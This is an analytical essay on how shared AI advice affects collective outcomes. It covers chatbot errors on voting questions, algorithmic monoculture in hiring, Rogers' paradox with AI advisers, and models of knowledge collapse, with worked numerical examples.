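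Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. If all seven services gave about the same number of answers, the other four must have averaged about 7 percent. The figures come from an interim report, and the nonprofit planned to publish its full methodology after the election.

These rates don't show how many people would get a wrong answer at the same time. Suppose 1,000 voters in one county ask Copilot about the same deadline. An error rate of one in four could mean that about 250 of them get a wrong answer, or that all 1,000 do on a quarter of such questions. Testers would have to ask the same question many times to tell which. States United's *AI and Elections* describes answers from ChatGPT and Google AI as inconsistent, which suggests that users don't all get the same wrong answer.

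A voter who misses a deadline can't recover that vote, but most such losses are separate from one another. They could change a result if they fell mainly on one side's supporters in a close race. This might happen if the two sides' supporters tend to use different languages. Gardner reported that the services refused or failed to answer 32 percent of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English.

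Timing also makes these errors hard to correct. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.5 percent of US conversations with Claude in the week it analyzed concerned elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the share on Election Day at more than 5 percent. A correction issued the next day would have come too late to help those people vote.

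Most users wanted information and didn't ask Claude to choose for them. But people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. Those votes are combined into a majority decision, so the models of partial copying also apply to them.

Switching to another chatbot may not help if the error comes from a source that several chatbots use. In October, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted fabricating survey data. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) found the firm's polls in AI answers about 15 races. Major poll aggregators had also used the polls, so people who never consulted an AI were exposed too.

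### Two firms and one hiring algorithm

People who act separately may also compete for the same thing. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies two firms that each hire one person from the same applicants. Each firm can have its own staff rank the applicants or buy a more accurate ranking from a company that sells both firms the same one. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. Total welfare is the combined value of the two people hired.

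Suppose one outstanding applicant is worth 100 to either firm, and the many others are worth nothing. Each firm's staff ranks the outstanding applicant first half the time, independently of the other firm's staff. The algorithm ranks that person first 60 percent of the time and second 12 percent. For simplicity, assume that two separate rankings never put the same ordinary applicant first. The table gives a firm's expected gain.

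| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 37.5 | 35 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 45 | 36 |

If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires first gets the outstanding applicant 60 percent of the time. The other has to take the algorithm's second choice, who is the outstanding applicant 12 percent of the time. Each firm is equally likely to hire first, so its expected gain is 36. If a firm keeps using its own staff to choose while its rival uses the algorithm, its expected gain is 50 when it hires first. When it hires second, the outstanding applicant is still available 40 percent of the time, and its staff picks that person in half of those cases, for an expected gain of 20. Its overall expected gain is therefore 35.

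Each firm improves its chance of hiring the outstanding applicant by switching to the algorithm, from 37.5 to 45 percent if its rival hasn't switched and from 35 to 36 percent if it has. But when both switch, each firm's chance falls from 37.5 to 36 percent, and the chance that either hires the applicant falls from 75 to 72 percent. That combined chance is highest, at 80 percent, when only one firm switches. The second firm to switch raises its own chance by 1 percentage point and lowers its rival's by 9.

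Kleinberg and Raghavan's general proof depends on two conditions for the firm that hires second. The firm must do better with an equally accurate independent ranking than with its rival's. It must also do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because a stronger applicant is then more likely to remain.

When the algorithm is only slightly more accurate than the firms' own staff, a firm whose rival uses it prefers its own staff, because an independent ranking is worth more than the small gain in accuracy. As the algorithm's accuracy rises, it reaches a level at which the firm does equally well with either. At that level, both firms would be better off without the algorithm, because a firm using its own staff does better against a rival that also uses its own staff, and is therefore a weaker competitor, than against one that uses the algorithm. Slightly above this level, both firms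 strictly prefer to use the algorithm, but total welfare is still lower than if neither did.

In the example, if the algorithm's chance of ranking the outstanding applicant second is held at 12 percent, sharing it does harm only when it ranks that person first between about 59 and 63 percent of the time. Below that range, at most one firm adopts the algorithm, and above it, firms that share the algorithm find the outstanding applicant more often than they would with separate staff. The theorem proves that harm occurs at some level of accuracy, not that every shared algorithm does harm.

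### When a shared algorithm does little or no harm

The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are mostly small. With three applicants and normally distributed errors of judgment, total value can be about 4 percent lower than if both firms had used their own staff. In an example with three firms and four applicants, each firm gets 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. If bad hires cost more than they produce, the loss can be much worse, because it can turn a positive total negative.

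In Plackett-Luce, a standard model of ranking, sharing a ranking has no effect on how well firms hire. Each place in the ranking goes to one of the remaining applicants at random, with better applicants more likely to get it. The algorithm's second choice is therefore as good as the first choice of a separate ranking of the applicants who remain. With 15 applicants and errors that are occasionally very large, a firm can do better using its rival's ranking than using an independent one of equal accuracy.

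Later theory also suggests that losses may be modest. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues, with supporting simulations, that making a shared tool available can lower welfare only modestly if firms choose rationally whether to adopt it. It contrasts this with an earlier model by Peng and Garg, in which universal use of one algorithm can be arbitrarily worse than separate judgments. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a hiring market with advice and concludes that shared algorithms pose no grave risk to overall welfare there.

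Sharing a tool is also less of a problem if the tool preserves the information from separate judgments. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* considers a tool that gives every firm the average of the estimates they would have made separately. The firms then all use the same scores, but these contain far more information than the scores from a single ordinary algorithm.

Firms can also use the same scores in different ways. If every firm interviews the top scorers, each applicant gets the same decision everywhere, and firms waste interviews on people other firms will hire. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that welfare can improve greatly when firms consider one another's choices, for example by interviewing some people further down the list. This would also give applicants the algorithm underrates a better chance. Even when overall welfare is high, though,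 the same applicants may be rejected everywhere.

These conclusions depend on assumptions about how rankings go wrong. Kleinberg and Raghavan derive the conditions under which harm can occur, but they don't measure how often real employers use algorithms under those conditions.

### How copying can use up new information

The hiring model covers a single round of decisions. Over many rounds, copying can also reduce how much new information people gather. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers modeled people in a changing world who either learn about it themselves or copy someone else. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) describes his model and extends it to AI.

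Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points. A learner gives up 3 points to investigate and is right 90 percent of the time, for an average of 6 points. A copier gives up nothing and repeats a randomly chosen person's answer from the previous round. In one round out of ten, the world changes and every old answer becomes wrong.

| Share who copy | Share of answers that are right | Learner's payoff | Copier's payoff | Average payoff |
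|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 90% | 6.0 | 8.1 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 82% | 6.0 | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| 78% | 67% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 47% | 6.0 | 4.3 | 4.4 |

The first copiers do better than learners because they get nearly the same accuracy without the effort of learning for themselves. As more people copy, fewer discover when the world has changed, and outdated answers circulate for longer. People keep switching to copying until its payoff is no higher than that of learning, which happens when 78 percent copy. The average payoff is then 6, the same as if nobody could copy. Anthropologists call this Rogers' paradox. Copying could raise the average to 6.7 if only half the people did it, but each remaining learner would still gain by switching to copying.

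Accuracy also falls from 90 to 67 percent. The population is no worse off only because most people avoid the effort of learning for themselves. An outsider who asked a random member would be much less likely to get the right answer.

In 2007, Magnus Enquist and colleagues proposed a solution in which people copy first, check whether the answer works, and investigate for themselves only if it fails. If everyone in the example does this, and they can spot every failure without reducing their payoff, 99 percent of answers are right and the average payoff rises to 9.6. Only about 11 percent of people have to investigate for themselves in a typical round. If people notice only half of the failures, 89 percent of answers are right and the average payoff is still 8.6.

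People also have a reason to check. When everyone else checks perfectly, someone who copies without checking gets 8.9 points, while someone who checks gets 9.6. In the earlier examples, checking an adviser helped only onlookers, but here the checker can replace a failed answer with a better one.

The solution works only if people can recognize a failure in time. A programmer who runs code from an AI system often learns at once if it doesn't work, but a voter with the wrong registration date may not find out until they reach the polling place. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out that voting rules change between elections and differ by state and often by county. An answer that worked last time may therefore be out of date. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated.

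### An adviser that learns from its followers

Collins and colleagues add to Rogers' model an AI that learns from the whole population in each round and that people can copy without a penalty. Its answers are therefore right as often as the average person's were. In their simulations, the population settled at the same level of understanding with the AI as without it, about 0.58 on a scale where 1 means everyone knows the best current behavior. The result didn't change when they made the AI more attractive by raising the penalty for copying other people.

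Withholding the AI whenever it was less reliable than individual learning greatly reduced people's use of it but didn't improve the long-run result. Letting people reject the AI's answer and then investigate for themselves did improve it, though less when the world changed very quickly. The population could also improve substantially if the AI investigated the world itself, used few resources to do so, and usually succeeded. An AI that investigated often but badly lowered everyone's understanding unless people checked its answers.

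Collins and colleagues then assumed that each use of the AI makes a person 10 percent less likely to succeed at learning alone, so a 63 percent chance of success would fall to 22 percent after ten uses. The population ended up with less understanding than when people checked the AI's answers without losing skill. When people could also copy other people, which carried a larger penalty than using the AI but didn't reduce their skill, they gradually used the AI less and understanding stayed high.

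*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a world that doesn't change. Everyone starts with one piece of evidence about an unknown number, then repeatedly averages the beliefs of the people they listen to with an AI's output. The AI trains on people's current beliefs. No new evidence arrives, so the ideal outcome is for everyone to reach the plain average of the original evidence.

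Suppose a fifth of the people start with an average estimate of 130 and the rest with an average of 100, so the ideal answer is 106. The smaller group writes more, so its beliefs make up 60 percent of the AI's training data. If everyone gives the AI half the weight and splits the rest equally among the other people, and the AI replaces half its old view in each round, everyone soon agrees on 112. The AI has doubled the smaller group's influence from 20 to 40 percent, but people can't tell this from the final agreement.

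Better training weights could correct the imbalance, but the right weights depend on who listens to whom and how much each person relies on the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the AI updates too quickly, no range of weights improves learning across all the plausible cases they consider. If it updates slowly enough, such a range exists. They also find that separate systems trained on local or specialized groups improve learning in all the cases they consider, and that replacing those systems with one global system worsens learning on at least one topic.

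This seems to conflict with Collins and colleagues' finding that an AI does harm when it updates too rarely, but the two models make different assumptions. Collins and colleagues assume a changing world, where an AI that updates slowly spreads outdated answers. The other model has no new evidence, so an AI that updates quickly mostly takes in beliefs it has already shaped. Real systems face both risks, and neither model shows which is larger.

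There is little direct evidence of the full loop, in which AI learns people's mistakes and passes them back to people. Spiro found that AI models share biases that people had before ChatGPT, which fits the first step, but did not detect those mistakes passing from the models to skilled forecasters.

### When people stop producing new knowledge

AI advice can also reduce the supply of new knowledge if people put less effort into learning. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, assume that good decisions need both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. In their model, people acquire both through the same effort. What they learn about the general subject also becomes available to others, but they ignore this benefit when deciding how much effort to put in.

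The AI in the basic model gives accurate advice about each person's own case but adds nothing to general knowledge. Let *X* measure how precise the community's general knowledge is, *E* the total effort people make, *λ* how much that effort teaches the community, and Σ² how much the world changes in each period. Then

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + \lambda E_t} + \Sigma^2$$

General knowledge becomes more precise with effort and less precise with change. If the amount of change, Σ², is 0.1 and people's effort adds 5 to the precision, *X*, in each period, *X* stays at 5. If they permanently halve their effort, *X* settles at about 3.9. If they stop entirely, it falls to 3.3, 2.5 and 2.0 over the next three periods and continues towards zero.

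A fixed cut in effort therefore lowers general knowledge without destroying it, but effort can keep falling. Better advice about particular cases makes people's own effort less worthwhile, so they learn less and general knowledge declines. People need general knowledge to apply what they know about a particular case, so that knowledge becomes less useful too, and they cut their effort again. If effort responds strongly enough and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge falls to zero in the long run. Each person benefits from the advice when they take it, but later generations inherit less general knowledge.

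In this model, making the AI more accurate can raise welfare up to a point and lower it beyond that. Better ways of pooling what people learn always raise it. In a summary from the MIT Stone Center, the policy derived from the model is a moratorium on AI agents to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy.

The assumption that AI adds no general knowledge is too strong for some fields. Acemoglu and colleagues mention AI's role in designing new proteins. In an extension of their model, AI generates knowledge that can partly replace what people produce. General knowledge can then still fall to a low level, but not to zero.

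*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that collapse follows only if people sharply reduce their effort once AI meets their immediate needs. Professional standards or curiosity may keep them learning. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations are identical and don't overlap, and argues that including older people who pass on knowledge would change its conclusions about stability.

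Some evidence supports part of the mechanism. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, as people turned to AI for the same help. Other research found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. These studies show people contributing less to two public stores of knowledge, but not that programmers know less or that people's effort falls sharply enough to cause a collapse.
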